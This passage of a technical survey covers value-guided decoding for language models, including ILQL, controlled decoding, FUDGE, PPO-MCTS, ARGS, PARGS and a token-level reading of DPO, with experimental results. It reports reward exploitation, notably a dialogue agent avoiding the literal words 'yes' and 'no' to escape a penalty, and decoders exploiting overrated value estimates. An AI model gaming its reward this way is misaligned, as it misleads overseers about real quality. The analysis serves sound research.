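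ILQL's decoding formula looks like the KL-regularized optimum with w = 1/β, but the Q-values are different. As *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) points out, ILQL estimates values for a policy that maximizes reward with no penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The decoder follows a different policy that stays closer to the reference, so a token's Q-value may be high because of good endings that the decoder is unlikely to write.

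Snell and colleagues tried values of w up to 32. At w = 32, if a token has a reference probability of one in a million, overestimating its value by only 0.43 makes it about as likely as the ordinary tokens.

### Several steps of improvement, tested on Wordle

A critic trained at τ = 0.5 learns the value of the policy that produced the data. Using the critic to choose high-value tokens improves on that policy once, which researchers call single-step improvement. FUDGE, a 2021 method that steers a frozen model with a classifier, does this. With τ above 0.5, each round of training builds on the better choices found in the previous round, so the improvement can compound.

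Snell and colleagues built a data set to distinguish the two approaches. In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters were right. They gave a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. Of the recorded games, 9% came from a strong player, 45.5% from a mediocre one, and 45.5% from a saboteur that made the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them.

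The strong opening therefore led to a bad game about five times out of six. Suppose that after the opening the strong player loses 2 more points and the saboteur loses 4, while the mediocre player loses 3 from a comparable position. The average after the strong opening is −3.67, so a single-step critic ranks the mediocre line higher. At τ = 0.9 the expectile is −2.72, which ranks the strong opening higher. At τ = 0.7 it is −3.37, so the mediocre line still ranks higher.

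As this reasoning predicts, ILQL's trained Q-function gave higher values to the optimal actions more often than the single-step one did. One sentence in the paper's main text gives the opposite preference for ILQL, but the design of the data and the figure caption both support this reading. Kostrikov and colleagues had seen a similar gap in mazes that a simulated four-legged robot must cross, where the data contain few or no complete good routes. Implicit Q-learning scored 378.0 in total on these tasks, against 125.3 for a single-step method.

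The advantage was much smaller on natural games. Snell and colleagues collected 214,930 Wordle results that people had posted on Twitter. The posts show only the colours of the feedback, so the researchers filled in words that matched them. ILQL averaged −2.13, the single-step critic −2.23 and plain fine-tuning −2.61. The single-step critic therefore achieved about four fifths of ILQL's gain over fine-tuning.

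This data set also shows how much the decoder depended on the reference policy. A decoder that ignored the reference and chose the token with the highest Q-value scored −6.00 at every τ, losing every game. The cross-entropy weight on Wordle was only 0.0001.

### Visual Dialogue

In the Visual Dialogue task, the model asks questions about a hidden image, another model answers, and the first model loses 1 point each turn until a third model can pick out the image well enough. On this original reward, ILQL (−5.21) scored about the same as fine-tuning (−5.25), because the recorded questions were already good. Snell and colleagues then subtracted 2 points whenever the other speaker answered exactly "yes" or "no", which made the recorded questions poor examples.

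The table gives each method's best score on this yes/no reward and the standard deviation of its scores across the hyperparameter settings tried.

| Method | Best score | Spread over settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| Single-step critic | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| Decision transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| Per-token CQL | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Fine-tuning on the best dialogues | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| Ψ-learning | −10.05 | 0.60 |
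| Fine-tuning | −10.85 | not applicable |

The decision transformer is a language model that takes a desired total reward as input and imitates recorded examples that achieved it. Ψ-learning, the Way Off-Policy update, was unstable in this test and often produced incomprehensible text. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

The CQL result is the most informative about value exploitation. This baseline differs from ILQL only in using a hard maximum over the whole vocabulary in its target, so comparing the two shows the effect of ILQL's expectile. With a cross-entropy weight of 0.1, relying more on the learned values by raising the guidance strength from 4 to 8 to 16 lowered the dialogue score from −10.08 to −10.97 to −12.92, eventually below that of a model with no learned values.

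ILQL's lead over the single-step critic is modest. Snell and colleagues tried 12 settings of ILQL and four of the single-step critic, and reported each method's best score in the simulator. Only four of the 12 ILQL settings beat the best single-step one. At τ = 0.7, ILQL leads by 0.2 to 0.5 points at every guidance strength, but at τ = 0.9 the two methods perform about equally. A purely offline learner couldn't use simulator scores to choose the best setting. *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024), which adopts ILQL as the state of the art for offline learning on language, notes that there is no clear criterion for choosing among its trained models.

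ILQL scored best here when it followed Q alone, although following Q alone had lost every game of Wordle. The cross-entropy weight was 1.0, ten thousand times the weight used for Wordle, which probably explains much of the difference. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the Wordle networks started from random weights.

Snell and colleagues also tested other ways of generating text from the values. One, which Kostrikov and colleagues use, trains a separate policy on the recorded tokens, weighted by their advantages. It reached −5.96 at its best setting but only about −12 at the other two. Another method scores whole sampled replies instead of tokens. It reached −5.89 but took about four times as long per dialogue.

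The agent trained on the yes/no penalty scored well, but it partly exploited the reward by learning to avoid the two literal words. Its score dropped from −5.57 to −8.24 under a stricter version that also penalized answers such as "I can't tell" and "yes it is". The example dialogues also contain repetition, such as one agent asking about the colour of people's shirts and trousers, then asking both questions again.

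### Perfect scores on Reddit

Snell and colleagues next trained models to reply to Reddit posts, using 4 million comments. A toxicity filter gave −10 to toxic replies, −5 to moderately toxic ones and 0 to the rest. ILQL scored 0.0 ± 0.0, against −0.74 for fine-tuning on non-toxic comments only and −3.51 for fine-tuning on all comments. For upvotes, the reward was 10 for a comment with a positive vote count and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on the real votes scored 9.83, and one trained on a classifier's predictions scored 10.0. The same classifier scored both agents, so neither result is based on votes from actual readers.

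Zero variance means that every sampled reply received the same label. With 1,024 replies, that is compatible with a true toxicity rate of up to about 0.3%. The matching labels don't show how varied the model's replies could still be. Snell and colleagues estimated each policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible replies. For comparison, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

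| Policy | Toxicity score | Entropy (nats) | Real-upvote score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −3.51 | 137.7 | 4.87 | 127.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best comments | −0.74 | 80.8 | 7.06 | 100.8 |
| ILQL, strength 1 | −2.15 | 290.0 | 6.29 | 39.1 |
| ILQL, strength 4 | −0.47 | 151.5 | 7.47 | 7.9 |
| ILQL, strength 8 | −0.12 | 79.2 | 9.05 | 1.6 |
| ILQL, strength 32 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 9.83 | 0.18 |

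The outputs that earned perfect scores had lost almost all their diversity. The upvote agent's entropy is 0.18 nats, less than that of a coin toss, and it writes nearly the same reply every time it sees a given post. Overlap with the comments people wrote, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 7 for fine-tuning to 0.15. In a study with 41 people, raters judged the toxicity agent's replies more diverse at strength 4 than at strength 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons.

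The toxicity results are still good at moderate strength. At strength 4, ILQL removed most of the toxicity and kept its entropy above plain fine-tuning's. At strength 8, its entropy matched that of fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, with a much better score. Human raters agreed with the filter, marking 4 of 164 replies as toxic at strength 4 and none of 164 at strength 32, compared with 43 of 159 for fine-tuning. ILQL was also robust to noisy labels. After the researchers randomly relabelled moderately toxic comments as harmless or highly toxic, its score at strength 8 fell only from −0.12 to −0.23, while that of filtered fine-tuning fell from −0.74 to −1.61.

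The upvote gains look much less convincing. ILQL beat filtered fine-tuning only at settings where its entropy had fallen below 8 nats, compared with 100.8. Human raters couldn't check the scores because they couldn't reliably judge whether a comment would earn upvotes. Snell and colleagues mention that many of the comments were short phrases like "Yes" or "Thank you".

The single-step critic failed more visibly. Stronger optimization of its estimate reduced the score on real upvotes from 6.23 at strength 1 to 4.66 at strength 2 and only 0.09 from strength 8 upwards, where the policy's entropy was 0.00. The critic's training differed from ILQL's only in using τ = 0.5 instead of 0.6. Once a policy has collapsed to one reply per post, its score depends on which reply that is, and such a small change in training may be enough to determine it.

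Both upvote agents scored −5.00 on toxicity with no spread, so the filter labelled all their replies moderately toxic. Plain fine-tuning did better, at −3.51. Neither the upvote reward nor any other part of the method penalized toxicity. The identical labels could also come from a few stock replies that the filter happened to classify as moderately toxic. The toxicity agent, by contrast, scored 9.07 on predicted upvotes.

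### LMRL-Gym

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), which Snell co-authored, tested ILQL on a broader set of multi-turn conversations and games. The benchmark has eight tasks, two of which come in an easier version that reveals the player's position and a harder one that hides it. Each task has recorded data and a simulator that plays the other side. The researchers compared ILQL with a method they call Monte Carlo returns, which trains a critic directly on the total reward that followed each recorded token, without bootstrapping. They also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, which could gather new data from the simulator.

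A score of 0 is the worst possible result, 50 is the average of the data and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Monte Carlo critic | ILQL | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| House navigation, position shown | 53.7 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House navigation, position hidden | 49.7 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
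| Wordle | 79.9 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL won clearly in the mazes and did well in house navigation, which was designed so that a good route required joining parts of different recordings. The Monte Carlo critic beat ILQL on the chess endgames and all three conversation tasks, although the critic can make only one step of improvement. The difference was about 0.3 questions in Twenty Questions and 1.3 in Guess My City. In Car Dealer, where the model plays a salesman, ILQL scored below the average of its training data. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may be harder to scale to complex language.

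This fits the concern that a bootstrapped critic passes its errors from token to token, but the comparison doesn't establish that it does. On the conversation tasks, the Monte Carlo critic used a guidance strength of 16 and ILQL only 4, so part of the gap may come from weaker steering. The researchers also set τ to 0.99 in the mazes and 0.7 everywhere else, so ILQL's target came closest to a true maximum on the task where ILQL gained most. They judged both critics only by the resulting games and conversations, and didn't check the predicted values against the rewards that followed.

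## 2017 to 2024: Steering a frozen model with a learned value function

ILQL learns from recorded text to estimate the value of the best available continuation. A related family of methods starts with a model that already writes well and estimates only how good that model's own continuations tend to be. Developers keep the model's weights fixed and use the estimates to guide it as it generates text, so they can change the goal by swapping the value function.

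The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers in 2017 trained value networks to predict the BLEU score an unfinished translation would reach once completed. They combined this prediction with the model's word probabilities during decoding. In the same year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Learning to Decode for Future Success* used a variant of Q-learning to optimize BLEU or ROUGE, according to *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

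### One decoding step

The later methods share a decoding loop built around a prefix scorer, a network that reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward of the finished one. For each new token, the decoder does the following:

1. It takes the reference model's probabilities for the next token and keeps the k most likely candidates. Published settings for k range from 5 to 200.
2. It appends each candidate to the text and passes each extended text to the prefix scorer, which returns a value V.
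3. It multiplies each candidate's reference probability by exp(V/β).
4. It rescales the products so that they sum to one, samples a token, and adds it to the text.

Suppose a visitor asks "May I take photos in the museum?" and the model has written "Yes, but". The decoder keeps three candidates, with these invented numbers:

| Next token | Reference probability | Prefix score | Probability at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
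|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| "only" | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| "please" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

These KL weights correspond to guidance strengths of 2 and 10. At the higher strength, "please" becomes the most likely token. Suppose the scorer overrates polite words. Answers that continue with "please" usually end in a courtesy and leave out the ban on flash, so the token's true value is 0.2. The chosen token's average predicted value rises from 0.59 under the reference model to 0.62 at β = 0.5 and 0.77 at β = 0.1. Its average true value stays at 0.56 at β = 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at β = 0.1.

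The cut-off in step 1 limits this kind of exploitation, because the decoder can't choose a token outside the top k, however much the scorer overrates it. The decoder can still choose overrated tokens inside the top k, such as "please".

### From a classifier to a value function

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted a model to write text with a chosen attribute, such as formality or a rhyme. By Bayes' rule,

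P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far + next token)

The language model supplies the first factor on the right, and a small classifier supplies the second. Yang and Klein trained the classifier on every prefix of every example, using the label of the finished text. It therefore predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, not whether the prefix already has it.

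This classifier is a value function in the sense of the KL-regularized objective. If the reward is the log-probability that the finished text has the attribute, and β = 1, then the classifier's output is exp(V(s)). With a perfect classifier and no cut-off, the decoder would sample from the reference model's distribution, restricted to texts with the attribute. Yang and Klein point out that multiplying the classifier's outputs by a constant would strengthen the control, but they chose not to because it departs from Bayes' rule.

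The cleanest test of FUDGE was completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence, and a rule-based program checked all three. FUDGE trained a separate predictor for each condition on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium, which contained almost no correct couplets, and added up the three log-probabilities during decoding. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the unguided one. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", the model wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. The text became somewhat less fluent. Its average perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose from 44.3 to 70.9.

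Mudgal and colleagues extended the method from yes-or-no attributes to any numerical reward. They defined the value of a prefix as the average final reward when the reference model finishes the text. They proved that the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence for the next token comes from multiplying each reference probability by exp(guidance strength × value).

That result applies to a decoder that steers one token and then lets the reference model finish alone. The real decoder also steers every later token, so the plain average is lower than the KL-regularized value.

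### Two ways to train the prefix scorer

Mudgal and colleagues compared two training methods. One, which they call CD-FUDGE, samples complete responses from the reference model, computes each one's reward, and trains the scorer to predict that reward from every prefix. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average reward, so the targets are correct on average, but any single target can be far off. In the earlier museum example, the state "No, it is" has a value of 0.80, but each sampled answer gives a target of either 1 or 0.

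Their other method, CD-Q, uses a Bellman backup. For an unfinished text, the target is the scorer's own value for each possible next token, averaged using the reference model's probabilities:

target(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) V(s + a)

At the end of the text, the target is the actual reward. For "No, it is", an accurate scorer would produce a target of 0.80 every time, but any error in its scores for the continuations carries over into the target. CD-Q can also learn from text the reference model did not write, provided the developers have a reward for each response and can run the reference model to get its probabilities.

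Neither target takes a maximum over tokens, so training does not accumulate the overestimates that a hard maximum produces. But the decoder can still exploit errors in the trained scorer.

When the reward was response length, CD-FUDGE's predictions for complete responses were much noisier than CD-Q's. On human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the two were about equally accurate, and both were worse than the reward model that supplied their training signal. Given pairs of complete responses from a held-out test set, the reward model picked the preferred one 70.9% of the time, CD-FUDGE 62.9% and CD-Q 63.1%, where chance is 50%. Both methods had therefore lost much of the reward model's information, even on complete responses, where there was no future text to predict. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the loss to noisy training data.

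### Single tokens or blocks of tokens

A prefix scorer can also choose among blocks of several tokens. In blockwise decoding, the reference model samples K continuations of M tokens each, the decoder keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and the process repeats from there. An odd token can therefore appear in the output only if the reference model samples it. Best-of-K is the limiting case, in which each block is a complete response and the reward model scores it directly.

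Mudgal and colleagues tested all of these with a small language model, PaLM 2-XXS, and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model. A method is better if it earns more reward for the same divergence. They considered only divergences below 10, because policies show clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

The length experiment used a reward that is easy to measure accurately. Token-by-token guidance gave a better trade-off between length and divergence than direct preference optimization, and blockwise CD-Q did better still, matching best-of-K. With K = 6, it reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. This is plausible because the bound on divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K per block, which gives 2.9 both for three blocks at K = 6 and for one choice among 50 complete responses.

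On helpfulness and harmlessness, with the larger PaLM 2-L as the judge, token-by-token guidance improved only a little on the trained baselines. Blockwise guidance improved on them substantially, but neither version matched best-of-K. Blockwise CD-Q also fell short of best-of-K on summarization. Shorter blocks generally gave worse results, and the longest blocks tested had 32 tokens.

Scorer error would produce this pattern. Best-of-K never uses the scorer, blockwise decoding uses it once per block, and token-by-token guidance uses it at every token, when the text gives the least information about how it will end. Blockwise decoding did no worse than best-of-K on length, which CD-Q predicted well, but fell behind on preferences, which CD-Q predicted poorly. The pattern may also arise partly because token-by-token guidance optimizes the trade-off one token at a time, while the plots measure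 it over whole responses.

Guiding the model towards helpful and harmless answers also made the answers longer. When the researchers added a length penalty to offset this, the win rate fell, so some of the apparent gain in quality had come with the extra length. This points to a flaw in the reward rather than in the scorer.

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* reports stronger results with a value function learned only from the frozen model's samples. The method outperformed PPO and direct preference optimization on standard benchmarks and came close to best-of-128 with less computation. The paper attributes the advantage over PPO to greater stability, since PPO trains its value function for a policy that keeps changing. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it can also steer models available only through an API.

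### Search with the critic that PPO leaves behind

PPO trains a critic on partial text, and developers usually discard it once the policy is ready. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) instead used it for Monte Carlo tree search, the search method used by the Go program AlphaGo. They argued that most guided decoding relied on evaluators not trained on partial text, whereas PPO's critic learns to predict the return from partial text under the same policy that the decoder uses.

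To choose one token, their decoder, PPO-MCTS, builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four stages:

- **Select.** Starting from the current text, the search moves down the tree, favouring tokens with a high Q-value or a high policy probability and discounting those it has already visited often.
- **Expand.** At the first unexplored text, it adds the k most likely next tokens as new branches.
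- **Evaluate.** The critic scores that text, or the reward function does if the text is complete.
- **Back up.** The search updates the values along the path. The value of each text becomes the average of its branches' Q-values, weighted by how often the search has visited them.

After a fixed number of repetitions, the decoder picks a token according to how often the search visited it. Each new branch starts at its parent's value, instead of the zero used in standard tree search. PPO's Q-values can be in the tens, so with a starting value of zero, the first branch visited looked far better than the rest and the search degenerated into greedy decoding.

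Compared with ordinary sampling from the same PPO policy, PPO-MCTS raised the success rate by 34 percentage points when steering text towards positive sentiment and by 26 points towards negative sentiment, with similar fluency and diversity. It reduced toxicity by 34% in relative terms. Human raters preferred its dialogue answers by a margin of 5 points. Choosing the best of 50 complete samples with the same critic brought little or no gain in sentiment, so the benefit came from using the critic during generation.

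Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, built the scorer into the language model as an extra output, so it doesn't need a separate network. Their search won 79.7% of comparisons with greedy decoding. It scores each branch by the highest value among its descendants. If 64 endings were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest score would be too high by about 2.3 standard deviations of the error. PPO-MCTS averages the values instead, which reduces such errors, though it still visits overrated branches more often.

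### Reward models applied to unfinished text

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li's *ARGS* (2024) scores each unfinished response with an ordinary reward model trained on finished ones, instead of training a prefix scorer. The greedy version adds the weighted reward to the language model's score for each candidate token and picks the token with the highest total. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS as a token-level baseline, with 25 candidates and a weight of 0.5 or 1.0.

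The shortcut is cheap, but it relies on scores that the reward model never had to get right. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that the usual training loss leaves these scores undetermined. Reward models normally learn from pairs of responses through the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

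where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The proof writes the score of any text as the sum of one contribution per token. Training fixes the total for a finished response, but many different sets of contributions add up to the same total. The score of an unfinished text, which is a partial sum, can therefore take any value without changing the loss.

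A four-token response with a final score of 2 could have token contributions of 0, 0, 0 and 2. The decoder would then behave like the reference model until the last token. The contributions could also be 5, 0, 0 and −3, which would make the decoder strongly favor the first token even though the response is no better.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network need not behave that badly. It uses the same weights at every position, so it may apply some of what it learned about finished text to unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues tested this by cutting pairs of summaries to different lengths and asking two people which looked more promising. The reward model's preferences matched theirs 80% of the time on complete summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time at a quarter, half and three quarters of the length. There were only ten pairs at each length, before ties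 were excluded, so these figures are rough.

Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes too. If people preferred one response to another, the model learns to prefer the first i tokens of that response to the first i tokens of the other, for many values of i. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good response can have a worse opening, but the errors average out. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that one response will be preferred to the other. If two responses share an opening, the labels for it split evenly and the scores are equal.

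Decoding with prefix scores still doesn't reproduce the RLHF policy. The decoder's probability for token i is proportional to the ratio of the probabilities under two RLHF policies, one for texts of i tokens and one for texts of i − 1. To get the probability under a single policy for complete responses, the decoder would have to sum over every possible ending, which is infeasible.

The table gives average rewards on 100 samples per task, scored by a separate reward model trained on full responses. Standard errors are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

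| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS (greedy) | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS (greedy) | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS (sampling) | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The two greedy rows give the fairest test of the remedy because they use the same decoding rule. Training on prefixes raised the reward by 0.5 on summaries and 0.2 on UltraFeedback, but not at all on dialogue. ARGS also scored far above unguided sampling on summaries, so its scores for partial responses were not arbitrary in practice, although some of that gain could come from greedy decoding. Best-of-10, which scores only complete responses, scored much higher on dialogue and UltraFeedback.

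The computation that guidance adds depends on the scorer's size relative to the base model. With 10 candidates per token, guidance added 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large but 0.47 times for the larger Llama 2 7B. Best-of-10 always adds 9 times the base model's computation. With 5 or 10 candidates, the reward on summaries dropped when the guidance strength rose from 2.0 to 2.5.

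Rashid and colleagues also object that Controlled Decoding needs a new scorer for every new language model, because its values describe how one particular model finishes a text. Mudgal and colleagues had tested this by applying the scorer for PaLM 2-XXS to two larger PaLM 2 models, where it performed about as well as best-of-K. This is good evidence that a scorer can transfer within one family of models. PARGS's scores similarly depend on how the people or models that produced the preference data finish a text.

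### Measuring how incoherent the partial scores are

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. He trained reward models on 90% of a set of 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest, using either the complete responses or only the first half of each. Ordinary reward models scored close to chance on the half responses.

His remedy adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. One pulls the score at every token towards the model's own score for the finished response, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. These match the two ways of training a prefix scorer, regression on the final reward and a Bellman backup, except that the reward model's own final score replaces the reward. Both terms hold the target fixed and adjust the earlier score, which keeps the final score from being pulled towards earlier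 ones.

| Base model | First half, ordinary | First half, with added terms | Complete, ordinary | Complete, with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The ordinary models' scores jumped around from token to token and became meaningful only near the end of the text, as the theorem allows. The added terms did not reduce accuracy on complete responses as long as their weights were small. When Nikulkov gave the final-score term a weight of 1.0 instead of the 0.01 from the main experiments, accuracy on complete responses for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92.6% to 72.8%.

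Tests of each term alone on the same model help compare regression with bootstrapping. At a weight of 0.01, the final-score term raised accuracy on half responses from 53.4% to 77.9%, while the next-token term raised it only to 55.3%. The next-token term needed a weight of 3.0 to reach 82.1%, and at that weight accuracy on complete responses had fallen to 91.5%.

The high figures are partly due to the data. On a different set of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the improved model reached 66.1% on halves of responses and 72.5% on complete ones. A model trained on the main data set and tested on this one reached only 58.0% on halves.

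Nikulkov also tested whether the new scores are expected final rewards. The prediction error shrank as the text grew longer, but some of it remained until the end-of-text token. That token often brought a large jump, because until then the response could still add something right or wrong. The remaining error was also correlated with the score, and higher scores tended to understate the final reward. True expectations would not have this correlation, so he calls the scores approximate.

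He then used one of these models as both the reward model and a frozen critic in PPO. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while scores from a separate reward model stayed similar. The tests of the scores themselves all used recorded responses. A decoder that searches for high scores will also reach other texts, and accuracy on halves of recorded responses doesn't show how large the errors are on those texts.

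## 2024: Direct preference optimization read as a token-level Q-function

Nikulkov's models and the earlier prefix scorers are networks trained to evaluate unfinished text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains only the language model itself, on pairs of answers, and its original derivation treats each answer as a single action. In 2024, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived the same method token by token. They interpret a DPO-tuned model as already containing a value for every token, which anyone can compute by comparing the model's probabilities with those of the model it started from.

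### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two answers, one of which a person preferred. Call the preferred answer y_w and the other y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumed the Bradley–Terry model behind ordinary reward models, in which people prefer y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)) for some hidden reward r. An answer with reward 2 therefore beats an answer with reward 1 about 73% of the time. DPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, because it starts from the known KL-regularized optimum. For a whole answer treated as one action, this optimum is

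π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) drops out. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π_opt gives the DPO loss for one pair:

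−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward. It starts at zero for every answer because training begins from the reference policy, and the loss raises the preferred answer's implicit reward relative to the other's. Each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the margin between the two rewards grows. With β = 0.1, once the preferred answer has become e^10 times more likely than under the reference policy and the other e^10 times less likely, the margin is 2 and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

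The DPO loss depends only on how probable the two answers are relative to each other, so a model could halve the probability of both and move the freed probability to answers outside the data without changing the loss. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for a well-known side effect of DPO, in which even the preferred answers become less likely during training.

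### The derivation, token by token

With Q_ref for the Q-values of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, which include the term β log π_ref(a|s), the formulas for the KL-regularized optimum become

Q_ref(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s')

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q_ref(s,a)/β)

π_opt(a|s) = exp((Q_ref(s,a) − V(s))/β)

The last line is a softmax with temperature β, the same function a language model uses to turn its logits into probabilities. If the model samples at temperature β, its logits are therefore Q-values in this notation, and V is β times the logarithm of the softmax's normalizing sum. V has the same value as in the earlier notation.

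For an answer of T tokens, numbered from 0, the derivation has five steps.

1. Solve the Bellman equation for the reward: r(s_t,a_t) = Q_ref(s_t,a_t) − β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) − V(s_{t+1}).
2. Add this up over the answer, from t = 0 to T − 1. The left side is now the total reward R.
3. Move each V(s_{t+1}) next to the Q-value of the following token, where it belongs to the same state. The last one, V(s_T), is zero because the text has ended. Adding and subtracting V(s_0) completes the first pair, so R = V(s_0) + Σ_t [Q_ref(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t) − β log π_ref(a_t|s_t)].
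4. Replace Q_ref − V by β log π_opt, which gives R = V(s_0) + Σ_t β log(π_opt(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)).
5. Subtract the totals of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same V(s_0), which cancels just as β log Z(x) did.

The sum of the log-ratios over tokens is the log-ratio of the whole answer, so the resulting loss is the DPO loss again, unchanged. The gain is a formula for single tokens:

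β log(π_opt(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

The right side is the token's advantage in the KL-regularized problem. When the only reward comes at the end of the text, the implicit reward of each earlier token is the change in state value it causes. Summing the log-ratios up to any point in an answer gives the value of the unfinished text minus the value of the prompt, so the tuned model and its reference policy together can score prefixes.

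### Lemma 1, Theorem 1 and shaping

Two results support this reading. The first, Lemma 1, states that for a fixed reference policy and KL weight, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. The first step of the derivation recovers the reward from the Q-values. In the other direction, two different reward functions must give different Q-values at the last place in the text where the rewards differ, because all later values are identical. This argument requires a process that never returns to an earlier state, which holds here because the text only gets longer.

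Every language model is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, however its developers trained it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues warn that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. Being a Q-function for some reward is a very weak property, and it matters more whether that reward resembles what people wanted.

Theorem 1 states that implicit rewards of the form β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s) can represent any token-level reward, as far as Bradley–Terry preferences can tell rewards apart. The proof uses potential-based shaping, which changes a reward as follows:

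r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each token, where Φ is any function of the text so far. Over a whole answer, these terms sum to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero at every finished text, shaping changes the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so the preferences between answers stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. DPO's implicit reward is the true reward shaped with Φ = V.

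Shaping also accounts for the effect of adding a constant to every logit in one state. Adding 5, for example, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but raises V(s) by 5. The reward attributed to tokens chosen in that state goes up by 5, and the reward for the token that led there goes down by 5.

### A two-token example

Let the vocabulary contain only a and b, and let every answer have two tokens. The reference policy picks each with probability 0.5 and β = 1. The rewards are 2 for "aa", 0 for "ab", and 1 for both "ba" and "bb". Working backwards,

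V(a) = log(0.5e² + 0.5e⁰) = 1.434

V(b) = log(0.5e + 0.5e) = 1

V(prompt) = log(0.5e^1.434 + 0.5e) = 1.240

The optimal policy chooses a as the first token with probability 0.5 × exp(1.434 − 1.240) = 0.607. After a, it chooses a again with probability 0.5 × exp(2 − 1.434) = 0.881. After b, it chooses a or b with probability 0.5 each.

| Answer | Reward | Probability under π_opt | Implicit reward, token 1 | Implicit reward, token 2 | Sum plus V(prompt) |
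|---|---|---|---|---|---|
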